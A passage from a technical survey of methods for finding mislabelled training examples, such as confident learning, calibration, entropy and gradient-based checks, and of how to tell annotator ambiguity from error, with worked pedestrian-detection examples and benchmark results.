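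Averaging an image's loss over training discards the shape of its loss curve, which can also help reveal a wrong label. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026) trained a network for eight epochs on 10,788 photographs of the retina, after swapping the labels of 648 of them between "needs referral for diabetic eye disease" and "does not". They described each image's loss curve by six numbers, including its average and the epoch of its largest drop, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the images into two groups. The suspicious group contained 488 of the 648 errors and 492 correctly labelled images, a false negative rate of 25% and a precision of 50%. The network design dates from the mid-2010s, so these figures illustrate the method more than current performance.

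The missed errors included diseased eyes with small lesions and healthy eyes where water spots or lens stains looked like disease. In both cases, the picture seemed to support the wrong label.

### Confident learning

The same probability can mean different things for different classes. A probability of 0.75 for "pedestrian" is strong evidence from a model that rarely exceeds 0.6 for that class, and weak evidence from one that routinely gives pedestrians 0.95. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each class. Their method works as follows:

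1. Use cross-validation to get out-of-sample probabilities for every example. The probability of an example's own recorded label is its self-confidence.
2. For each class j, average the self-confidence of all the examples with label j. This average is the threshold t_j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there is one, count the example as a probable member of that class. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
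4. Enter the counts in a table, called the confident joint, with a row for each recorded label and a column for each probable true class. Entries off the diagonal are suspected errors.
5. Scale each row so that its total matches the number of examples with that label.

In a simpler task with two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", six examples labelled "pedestrian" have self-confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The "pedestrian" threshold is their average, 0.70. Suppose the "no pedestrian" threshold, calculated from other examples, is 0.80. The first five examples reach 0.70 and count as pedestrians. The sixth has a probability of 0.9 for "no pedestrian", which is above 0.80, so its label counts as an error.

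If the sixth value changes from 0.1 to 0.25, its probability for "no pedestrian" falls to 0.75, below the threshold, so it no longer counts as an error. The model still gives "no pedestrian" three times the probability of the labelled class, so a simple comparison of predicted class and label would flag the example. The change also raises the "pedestrian" threshold to 0.725, so the fifth example, at 0.7, drops out of the count too. The estimated number of errors falls from one to zero.

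The scaling in step 5 matters when many examples are left out. Suppose 1,000 examples have the label "pedestrian". The method counts 760 as pedestrians and 40 as "no pedestrian", and leaves out 200. It estimates the error rate as 40/800, or 5%, which implies 50 errors among the 1,000. This assumes the 200 uncounted examples contain errors at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful because the model was unsure about them.

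Northcutt and colleagues offer several ways to turn the counts into a list for review. By default, the method flags the 40 examples that it counted as errors. Another rule takes the 50 examples with the lowest self-confidence. A third takes, for each pair of classes, the examples where the probability of the other class exceeds that of the recorded class by the most. A developer who can review more examples can continue down the ranking, which would bring back the example with a self-confidence of 0.25.

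The table can also expose problems in the class definitions. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. It also showed that the dataset has two classes for the same type of swimsuit.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the default rule finds all the label errors, and only those, under certain conditions. The main condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Each label must also be more common among true members of its class than among members of any other class, and no example may reach two thresholds. The predicted probabilities can be imperfect as long as each stays on the correct side of its threshold. In one of their examples, a dog has an ideal probability of 0.9 for "dog" and the threshold is 0.8, so the prediction can be at most 0.1 too low.

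Instance-dependent noise breaks the first condition, so the guarantee no longer applies if annotators mislabel wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. The method is also a poor way to find outliers. A trial model may well spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for the parking receipt, and the method would then leave the receipt out of the count.

### Calibrating the predictions first

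A model's probabilities often don't match how often it is right, and class thresholds address only part of this problem. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the examples to which it gives a 70% probability of "pedestrian" are pedestrians. Models tend to be underconfident about a class that is much rarer than another, which makes correctly labelled examples of the rare class look like errors.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) corrects the model's probabilities before computing any detection score. The method uses a separate set of examples to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into actual class frequencies. The formulas for the scores stay the same, so the correction works with small-loss selection, area under the margin and other methods that use predicted probabilities.

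One example uses text messages, about 90% of them legitimate, that simple keyword rules had labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Without calibration, the five most suspicious messages according to area under the margin were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam. With calibration, the five included two spam messages labelled "legitimate" and one legitimate message labelled "spam". The other two were legitimate messages with the right label. The second list is more useful for a classifier that has to detect dangerous content, because it includes spam that the rules had missed.

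Chibane and colleagues found that even a few dozen calibration examples helped, and that gains levelled off after about 100. When the calibration labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training set, the benefit was smaller, but results were not significantly worse than without calibration. They tested a linear classifier on 19 text and tabular datasets, so the findings may not carry over to deep networks for images. They also chose their settings using clean validation labels, which a developer searching for errors may not have.

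Calibrating by class cannot protect a rare group within a common class. The model's probabilities may be well calibrated for pedestrians as a whole but too low for wheelchair users, whose correct labels will then still look wrong.

### Adding up signed entropy

A correctly labelled but difficult example can look much like an error for much of training. In a set of skin photographs, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* shows a mole with the correct label and another with the label "melanoma" whose entropy curves are almost identical. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

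entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same probability. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* adds a sign, which is positive if the predicted class matches the label and negative otherwise. The signed entropy integral is the sum of an example's signed values over all epochs, and a low total suggests the label may be wrong.

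Suppose that in one epoch the model gives both the wheelchair user and the crossing woman probabilities of 0.5 for "pedestrian", 0.3 for "no person" and 0.2 for "cyclist". The entropy is 1.03 for both. The epoch adds 1.03 to the wheelchair user's total because he is labelled "pedestrian", and subtracts 1.03 from the woman's because she is labelled "no person". A difficult example with a correct label usually gets negative values at first, but positive values outweigh them once the model has learned it.

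In a test on prostate tissue images with 10% planted errors, the full score reached an F1 of 73.2%. F1 fell to 51.8% without the sign, and to 41.7% when the score kept the sign but used only the last epoch.

The method assumes that the model stays unsure about wrong labels. If the model confidently contradicts a wrong label, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the signed entropy is only −0.11. Confident disagreement therefore counts as weaker evidence of a wrong label than hesitant disagreement, whereas with the logit margin it counts as stronger.

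To set a threshold, the developer adds a made-up class and assigns it to a random 1/(K + 1) of the dataset, where K is the number of real classes. These examples certainly have wrong labels, and their average score becomes the threshold. The paper acknowledges that this is partly a rule of thumb. Made-up labels are also more obviously wrong than a confusion between two similar diseases, so the threshold could miss realistic errors. The method doesn't cover ambiguous examples because it assumes that every input has one true label.

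### Comparing features inside the trial model

The last layer of a network, which turns several hundred features into a few class scores, is especially prone to fitting wrong labels. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) remove this layer and use the features just before it, because they reason that these features can still separate the true classes after the final predictions have adapted to the wrong labels.

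The method handles two classes at a time. It first reduces the features to a few dimensions, one along the line between the two class averages, where the classes differ most, and the others in random directions. It then fits a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, to each class, using a robust estimate based on the most tightly grouped examples so that scattered wrong labels do not distort the curve. Because the random directions affect the result, it repeats the process several times and averages the resulting densities.

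The score is a likelihood ratio:

ratio = density under the other class / density under the recorded class

If the crossing woman's features have a density of 0.02 under "pedestrian" and 0.002 under "no person", her ratio is 10. With a threshold of 5, the method would flag her label.

Chaudhry and colleagues found that confident learning missed many label errors in practice, so they developed this method, which found more errors on several medical image datasets without losing precision. It depends on each class having roughly bell-shaped features and mostly correct labels. A class made up of several distinct groups, such as people on foot and people in wheelchairs, fits the first requirement poorly. The method also produces a ratio for an input that belongs to neither class, and if that input is far from both class averages, the ratio usually favours the class with the wider spread. A high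 ratio for the parking receipt would therefore be weak evidence about its label.

### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

Someone who takes over a finished model and its training data may have no record of the training and no budget for more runs. The model's predictions may also match nearly every label, right or wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) uses the model's gradients instead. An example's gradient g contains one number per parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would affect its loss.

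In the layers they examine, each gradient combines two things: the activity that the image produces and an error signal that depends on the label. Memorising a label makes the error signal very small but leaves much of its pattern intact. Li and colleagues therefore remove the size and keep the pattern:

q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ |g(y)|

They average these patterns over all the examples with each label, then calculate how well an example fits label y:

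m(y) = similarity of q(y) to the average for y − highest similarity of q(y) to any other class average

The check finds the class, other than the recorded one, whose average is most similar to the example's pattern. It recalculates the gradient as if the example had that label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. Suppose the crossing woman's pattern has a similarity of 0.80 to "no person", her recorded label, and 0.85 to "pedestrian", so m is −0.05. With the label "pedestrian", the similarities might be 0.92 to "pedestrian" and 0.78 to the next class, which raises m to 0.14, so the check flags the example. The check needs no threshold and also proposes a new label.

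Li and colleagues tested the gradient check on CIFAR-10 photographs with human errors in about 40% of the labels. After 40 epochs, one network predicted 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing its predictions with the labels exposed only 1% of the errors. The gradient check flagged 72% of the errors, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Checking 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds, depending on the network.

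The share of examples flagged can also be used to estimate the error rate. This estimate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of errors found and divided by the precision, so it is too low when missed errors outnumber false alarms. In the 40-epoch test, the estimate was 28.9%, while the true rate in the sample was 39.4%.

The check also lets an outsider look for wrong labels in private data. A hospital could compute the necessary numbers on its own machines and send them to an auditor without sharing any scans. A three-class task requires ten numbers per scan, plus a few for each class.

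Each class needs enough examples for a reliable average. On a dataset with 100 classes, results were noticeably worse when the sample contained only about five images per class. The check found 28% of the errors between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of other errors. Its average AUROC on text was 72%, lower than on images.

A developer who trains the trial model may not need the gradient check. On the same CIFAR-10 labels, the ordinary loss after two epochs had an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with 96.5% for the gradient check on the finished network. Saving the losses from the first few epochs takes almost no extra computing resources.

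### Influence and data valuation

Gradients can also show how much a model depends on a particular training example. An influence function estimates how the loss on one example, z′, would change if another, z, had slightly more weight in training:

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix describing how the gradient of the overall training loss changes with the parameters. To look for label errors, a developer can calculate each example's influence on its own loss. This self-influence tends to be large for a mislabelled example, because similar examples don't share its label and the model can fit it only by learning from that one image.

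For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each, so practical methods approximate it or, like TracIn, leave it out. TracIn adds up the squared length of an example's gradient at several saved points in training, weighted by the size of the training steps. In tests by Li and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 labels, TracIn had an AUROC of 93.4% with five saved points, while self-influence from the finished network alone reached 74.7%. Self-influence shrinks with the loss as the network memorises its labels.

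Data valuation measures how much each training example contributes to accuracy on a separate validation set. Mislabelled examples tend to have a low or negative value. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and measure the change in accuracy, but a dataset of 100,000 examples would need 100,000 training runs. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the others. An exact calculation for just 20 examples involves more than a million subsets, so developers sample a small fraction of them or substitute a simpler model.

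These values are only as reliable as the validation labels. If the validation set also lists wheelchair users as cyclists, a correctly labelled wheelchair user in the training set will reduce the measured accuracy and look mislabelled.

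## Can ambiguity be told apart from error?

Suppose the pedestrian dataset contains 1,000 similar crops of teenagers straddling bicycles, each labelled once. About 800 are labelled "pedestrian" and 200 "cyclist". Two very different situations could have produced these labels.

In the first world, the crops are ambiguous. Among competent annotators, 80% would call such a teenager a pedestrian and 20% a cyclist, and everyone recorded the answer they meant to give. Each crop should therefore have a soft label of 0.8 pedestrian and 0.2 cyclist. In the second world, every competent annotator would say "pedestrian", but a fifth of the labels are slips, such as a wrong key press. The 200 "cyclist" labels are then errors that need correcting.

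The developer cannot tell from the data which world they are in. Each crop independently has an 80% chance of being labelled "pedestrian" in either world, so any set of labels is equally probable in both. A detection score is calculated from those data, so it cannot distinguish the worlds either, however good the model or large the dataset.

To tell ambiguity from error, the developer needs further information or an assumption. The developer could assume, for example, that annotators slip equally often on all inputs. If they mislabel only 1% of people who are plainly on foot, a slip rate of 20% for teenagers with bicycles is unlikely, and ambiguity is the better guess. This assumption fails when the slip rate depends on the input, which is called instance-dependent noise. Researchers often assume one of the two explanations from the start. Confident learning assumes that every input has a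 single true class, while *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, describe the general problem with this formula:

P(recorded label | x) = Σ P(recorded label | x, true class c) × P(true class c | x)

The dataset shows only the probabilities of the recorded labels, and many combinations of true class probabilities and labelling error rates can produce them. In one three-class example, the recorded labels have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One set of error rates that fits these numbers gives the second class a true probability of 59%, and another gives it 70%.

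Nguyen and colleagues show that, under their model, the solution is unique with at least 2C − 1 labels per example, where C is the number of classes, so a two-class task needs three. But they assume that all the labels of an example come from one hidden true class, whereas in the first world annotators hold different views of the same crop. If three people label each crop, all three agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, of the crops in both worlds. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest borrowing labels from similar examples to save annotation costs, but the neighbours of these crops have the same 80:20 mix.

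Asking the same person twice is more informative. If annotators disagree because they hold different settled views, each person repeats their answer, so their two labels always match. If they disagree because each person slips 20% of the time, and the slips are independent, the two labels match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

### What training dynamics report

Dataset cartography gives each example two coordinates on a map. The first, called confidence, is the average probability of the recorded label over training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, add a second, which measures how much that probability varies:

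variability = √((1/E) × Σ (p(t) − confidence)²)

Here p(t) is the probability of the recorded label after epoch t, and E is the number of epochs. If p is 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 over four epochs, confidence is 0.55 and variability is about 0.30.

Examples with high confidence and low variability are called "easy to learn", and those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn". Examples with high variability are called "ambiguous", which here means that the model's predictions fluctuated during training, not that annotators disagreed. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared both measures with the answers of five annotators per example and found that annotators disagreed more on examples with low confidence. Variability added little information about disagreement once confidence was taken into account.

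Low confidence also indicates label errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues swapped 1% of the labels in a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and a simple classifier that used only confidence separated the swapped labels from correct ones perfectly in a test sample. But they had chosen clear, easy sentences for the swaps. They then applied the classifier to the original labels and rechecked a sample by hand. They found that 67% of the flagged sentences were "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13% of the others. On a second dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%. These counts combine errors with ambiguous examples, so we can't tell from them whether the map separates the two.

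Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, argue that variability is the wrong measure of ambiguity. If a model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.5 at every epoch, variability is zero, although the model could hardly be less sure. Data-IQ splits the uncertainty into two parts:

model uncertainty = (1/E) × Σ (p(t) − confidence)²

data uncertainty = (1/E) × Σ p(t) × (1 − p(t))

Model uncertainty is the square of cartography's variability. Data uncertainty reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is always 0.5. Examples with data uncertainty below the dataset's median are "easy" if their confidence is high and "hard" if it is low. All other examples are "ambiguous".

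Suppose a trial model gives each of the 1,000 teenagers an 80% probability of being a pedestrian at every epoch, which is the best prediction in either world.

| Recorded label | Crops | Confidence | Variability | Data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 800 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cyclist | 200 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |

Cartography places the 200 "cyclist" crops in the hard-to-learn region, which suggests label errors. This is correct only in the second world. If most of the dataset is clear, Data-IQ classifies all 1,000 crops as ambiguous, which is correct only in the first. A real model would start to memorise the labels. This would shift the numbers, but in the same way in both worlds.

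Data-IQ makes more sense for medical records, the setting for which Seedat and colleagues built it. Two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes without anyone having made a mistake. More informative measurements can separate such patients. When Seedat and colleagues added useful measurements step by step to records of seriously ill hospital patients, the ambiguous group shrank. They note that ambiguity in images is very different.

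A model's confidence can also mislead a developer about where people disagree. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that confidence can be higher on posts that divide annotators, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. A developer who sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers may therefore miss the contested ones.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

An annotator's reason for a label can reveal whether they meant to give it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each pair made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same people read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted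 as an error if nobody who had given it still approved their own reason.

Under this definition, a label can count as an error even when half of the annotators judge it valid in the second round. In one such pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the price was in cents, but later rejected that reason, while two of the other three accepted it. The annotator may have noticed a mistake or may have found the other reasons more persuasive.

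The four annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 distinct labels, of which 129 were errors by this definition. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so the data contained both errors and valid disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then compared ways of ranking the labels from most to least likely to be an error. Average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking, is 100% if every error ranks above every valid label.

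| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Cartography's confidence | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the written reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the reasons | 46.5% | 47 |

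The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by how many of the four annotators gave them and using cartography to break ties. But the counts have a built-in advantage, because a label that only one annotator gave becomes an error as soon as that person changes their mind, while a label that all four gave becomes an error only if all four do.

Many of the methods' false alarms came from confusing ambiguity with error. About half of the first 100 labels that cartography flagged were valid answers to pairs with more than one valid answer. Of GPT-4's first 100 flags, 54 were false alarms, and at least 43 of those were on such pairs, so it rarely flagged a pair's only valid answer.

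A follow-up, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), tried to remove the human work by having four open-weight language models write reasons for the possible labels and then score them. The best average precision was 26.8%, slightly above cartography's and below that of GPT-4, which had scored the annotators' own reasons. The models produced reasons for nearly all three labels on every pair, while the annotators had supported 1.76 labels on average. The largest model had about 70 billion parameters and dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

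Zuo and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict how 100 crowd workers would divide their answers. Contrary to the team's expectations, removing the labels that annotators had acknowledged as errors made the predictions worse. KL divergence, which measures the mismatch with the crowd's answers and is zero for a perfect match, rose from 0.17 to 0.25. The annotators may have rejected some answers that many other people consider valid. The training method could also explain part of the rise, because it gave equal probability to every label left on a pair, so removing labels made the remaining answers look more certain. An annotator's change of mind is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of an error.

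### Ambiguous pedestrians

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied people in street scenes. A common rule labels anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian rather than a rider. This rule settles how to label the teenager unless a parked car hides his feet. The guidelines could cover hidden feet too, but Schwirten and colleagues point out that annotators cannot remember endless rules, and a long list causes mistakes of its own.

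Their measure of ambiguity uses answers to a simpler question, whether the object is a human being. Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they cannot tell:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |s − 1/2|

Here u is the share of annotators who cannot tell, and s is the share of the others who say "yes". Suppose ten people look at a blurred figure, and six say "yes", two say "no" and two cannot tell. Then u is 0.2, s is 0.75 and the ambiguity is 0.6. Ambiguity is 0 if everyone says "yes", and 1 if the answers split evenly or nobody can tell. An 80:20 split gives 0.4, whether the minority answers are careful judgements or slips.

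The EuroCity Persons dataset has only one published label for each person pictured. Collecting many annotators' answers for each would have been expensive, so the researchers used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. They removed training examples with an estimated ambiguity of 0.65 or more and compared the resulting pedestrian detector with one trained on all the examples.

The detector trained on the reduced data had higher precision, and on most test groups it had a better balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. But it found a slightly smaller share of the pedestrians, and the loss was largest for people partly hidden behind other objects. On that group, the detector trained on all the data had the better balance. The ambiguous examples contained a disproportionate number of partly hidden people, so removing them left the detector with fewer to learn from.

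Schwirten and colleagues present the result as an improvement that also saves training time and annotation costs, but they warn that it is important to check which examples are lost. Two of the four authors work at Quality Match, an annotation company. For a car's emergency brake, the small rise in missed pedestrians may matter more than the gain in precision.

A blurred figure also differs from the teenager on the bicycle, because a person either was or wasn't standing there. Schwirten and colleagues note that following the figure through neighbouring video frames could settle the question, but public datasets usually lack those frames.

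### Harmful content and unclear policies

With harmful text, there is often no such fact to recover. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) developed a filter for unsafe text in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They had 95 workers label 11,997 texts, with three workers per text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe for only 52.9% of the texts. For individual categories, full agreement ranged from 67.3% for toxic content to 95.5% for encouraging self-harm, with hateful content at 70.6%. Some of the high figures may be due to how rare the content is, since workers can easily agree that an ordinary forum comment does not encourage self-harm.

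Foo and Khoo attribute the disagreement to the task's subjectivity, because the workers had detailed instructions and the project had strong quality controls. The agreement rate alone cannot confirm this. It is almost exactly the 52% expected from three labels per text if every text had an 80:20 split, and that expected rate is the same in either of the two worlds. It would also arise if 63% of the texts divided people evenly and everyone agreed on the rest.

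They instead trained their classifier on labels from three language models. For the safe/unsafe decision, they kept only the texts on which all three models agreed, 72% of the total. On texts where the three workers were unanimous and so were the three models, the two groups gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. But that comparison covers only 3,332 texts, 28% of those the workers labelled, and leaves out every text on which the workers disagreed.

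Some disagreement comes from the policy rather than from the annotators or the text. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that annotation managers often treat all low agreement as error. Retraining annotators helps if they ignored clear instructions, but not if the instructions leave the answer open. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found both annotator error and policy ambiguity in safety labels for chatbot replies. Some annotators had misread what they were supposed to judge, which calls for clearer task instructions. Others marked a reply as unsafe because it deflected a problematic message without objecting to it. The policy did not say whether deflection was enough, so it needed clarifying.

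A developer can test for an unclear policy by clarifying it and checking whether annotators disagree less. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 31 randomly chosen Bluesky posts. Discussion resolved 21 of these and improved the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. With the improved guidelines, the two still disagreed on 283 posts elsewhere in the dataset, mostly about rude, intolerant or threatening content. The third annotator decided these as well, which gave each post a single label but did not prove that the outvoted annotator had made an error.

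Written rules can reduce disagreement without removing it. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) asked Arabic speakers to judge Facebook posts by the company's written standards and by their own opinion. Agreement was 0.52 with the standards and 0.37 without them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

It is harder to show that the remaining disagreement has nothing to do with the guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) refined its guidelines on about 50 pilot examples before five people labelled each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement. This evidence is weak because an unclear guideline usually has two plausible readings, so it would split five people into two groups rather than five.

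Annotators can also help sort their own disagreements. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed cases where their answers differed and marked each as an error, a subjective difference or a pair of answers that were both correct. Before the review, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

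Records of who gave each label can also help distinguish ambiguity from error. In a set of comments graded for the severity of cyberbullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that 68.7% of disagreeing pairs of labels were only one level apart, which suggests annotators were unsure where one level ends and the next begins. But when most annotators graded a comment as severe, 27% of the dissenting labels were "mild". Without annotator identities, the paper could not rule out occasional inattention.

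If the records identify the annotators, a developer can check whether the unusual labels come mainly from certain people. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model that assumes one correct label per group of annotators, such as an age group, and treats a label as noise when it departs from the annotator's own group. In simulations with a majority and a minority group, its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumed one correct label for everyone. However, the simulated annotators followed the model's assumption, and real groups disagree internally. A group whose members misread the guidelines in the same way would also look like a group with a different but valid view.

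### What soft labels preserve

If disagreement between annotators may be genuine, a developer can train the classifier on all their answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for this, reasoning that training labels should be probabilities because a classifier already produces a probability for each class. Developers can use the same approach for driving images.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which soft labels from about 51 annotators per image made classifiers more robust and better calibrated. But it notes that such studies had not systematically compared soft labels with label smoothing, which moves a small, fixed share of the probability to the other classes. Label smoothing might therefore provide some of the same benefit without extra annotators.

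Most projects also have far fewer than 51 annotators. In the hate-speech data of *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), each post has three labels, and a two-to-one vote becomes a soft label of 0.67 and 0.33. If 80% of competent annotators would call a text safe, a group of three will all say "safe" 51% of the time, split two to one in favour of "safe" 38% of the time, and mostly or all say "unsafe" about 10% of the time. None of these outcomes gives the correct soft label of 0.8.

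Soft labels suit the first world because they keep the minority's view. In the second world, they preserve the annotators' slips, and the classifier learns to give a probability of only 80% to "pedestrian" for teenagers who are clearly pedestrians. A majority vote among enough annotators would remove those slips, but in the first world it would erase a view that one competent annotator in five holds. That view can matter in a filter for dangerous content. If the classifier learns to give a text a 20% probability of being unsafe, the developer can still block the text by setting a low threshold. Training on the single label "safe" doesn't teach the classifier that some people saw a danger.

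## How many wrong labels do the checks miss?

Counting missed errors requires knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers can plant errors in a clean dataset, or have people relabel the examples and compare the answers. Checks tend to do much better on planted errors, and the type of error explains only part of the difference.

Pickler and colleagues used both planted and real errors in their 2025 benchmark. They planted errors in the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in seven tables of measurements. Some of these errors were uniform noise, and others were pair flips, in which every mislabelled example of a class gets the same wrong label. For real errors, they used CIFAR-10N, which combines the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators, and two collections of web images with unreliable labels, Clothing1M and Food-101N.

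For every method, the share of examples reviewed equalled the share with wrong labels, so a perfect check would miss none of the errors. With 20% of the labels wrong, random picks would miss 80% of the errors. The benchmark assumes that reviewers relabel every flagged example correctly.

The table shows the share of wrong labels each approach missed. "Averaged margin" is the margin of the averaged probabilities, which was the most reliable score in the benchmark. The confident learning column uses that method's default rule.

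| Dataset | Type of error | Error rate | Averaged margin | Confident learning | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 20% | 7.2% | 23.8% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority labels | Human | 9% | 23.4% | 52.5% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | Human | 40% | 12.6% | 27.8% | 60% |
| Clothing1M | Web labels | 38% | 28.4% | 41.6% | 62% |
| Food-101N | Web labels | 19% | 35.1% | 66.3% | 81% |

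On Food-101N, even the best of all the methods missed 33.1% of the errors.

In these five cases, confident learning's default rule flagged fewer examples than the budget allowed, and the benchmark filled the remaining places with randomly chosen examples. This does not fully explain confident learning's weaker results. When both methods flagged the same number of Food-101N images, confident learning missed 68.1% of the errors and the averaged margin missed 40.5%. In the same comparison on Clothing1M, confident learning missed 52.1% and the averaged margin missed 50.1%. A simpler rule, which flags any label that differs from the predicted class, missed fewer errors than the default rule in every row of the table. The default rule uses class thresholds to avoid flagging correct labels, and these seem to make it miss many errors.

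### What the gap does and doesn't measure

In the first two rows, the share of errors missed is about three times as high for human errors as for random ones, but the rows also differ in error rate and review budget, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. When 40% of the labels on the same photographs were human errors, the averaged margin missed only 12.6% of them.

The two sets of human labels also contain different mistakes. Three annotators labelled each photograph, and the 9% set uses their majority vote, so most of its errors are mistakes that at least two people made. The 40% set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three gave one, so it includes many mistakes that only one annotator made, which a model's predictions can more easily contradict. The checks miss a smaller share of the errors in the 40% set but leave more of its labels wrong, 5.1% compared with 2.1% in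 the 9% set.

The share of errors missed also depends on the dataset. All seven tabular datasets had 20% uniform noise, but the averaged margin missed from 0.2% of the errors (in a dataset of mushrooms) to 30.6%. Its worst result was on Cardiotocography, a medical dataset of 2,126 records of fetal heart rate and contractions in three classes. About 340 of the 1,700 training labels were wrong, and about 104 of these errors would remain after reviewers rechecked 340 records. Confident learning missed 41.0% of the errors in the same dataset.

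A method that groups examples by their loss curves did best on the medical records, missing 20.9% of the wrong labels, but Pickler and colleagues had given it the true error rate, which a developer would not know. The networks had memorised many of the wrong labels in this dataset. Using some checked labels to choose a better epoch cut the share missed by the ordinary loss from 47% to between 25% and 33%. On CIFAR-10N with 9% errors, similar tuning of the averaged margin cut the share missed only from 23.3% to 22.3%, and it required checked labels for at least 5% of the training set, more than half of the review budget.

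The choice of score matters more when the wrong labels in each class concentrate on one other class (pair flips). On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, cross-entropy at the last epoch missed 12.6% of the errors and the averaged margin missed 9.5%. With 20% pair flips, they missed 49.3% and 17.7% respectively. A developer who compares scores only on uniform noise could easily pick the wrong one.

In a more extreme case, one of Clothing1M's 14 classes had 1,185 wrong labels and only 149 right ones. Pickler and colleagues found that most methods did no better there than picking at random. As with the wheelchair users labelled "cyclist", the model had no correct majority to learn from.

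These networks were fairly small and were trained only on the data being checked. The benchmark included no text and no methods that use pretrained features. A developer with a stronger model may therefore miss fewer errors, depending on how the errors arose.

### Why human errors are harder to find

A fairer test of error type keeps the data and error rate the same. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) ran such a test in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They used TweetNLP, a set of 26,435 words and symbols from tweets, each labelled with its part of speech. Experts labelled the set, and crowd workers later relabelled it. To create realistic errors, the researchers replaced expert labels with crowd workers' conflicting answers.

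At a 5% error rate, uniform and class-dependent errors had high losses that were separate from those of correct labels. Human errors had widely spread losses that overlapped much more with those of correct labels. Real errors in IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, showed the same pattern.

In the pedestrian dataset, a random error might put the label "cyclist" on a clear daylight picture of a woman on foot. A trial model might give that label a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.6. An annotator is more likely to overlook a distant person at dusk and choose "no person". That picture may be hard for the model to classify too, so it might give "no person" a probability of 0.4, which is a loss of only 0.9. If the model gives the correct label on a picture of a wheelchair user a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.2, so that label looks more suspicious than the annotator's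 mistake.

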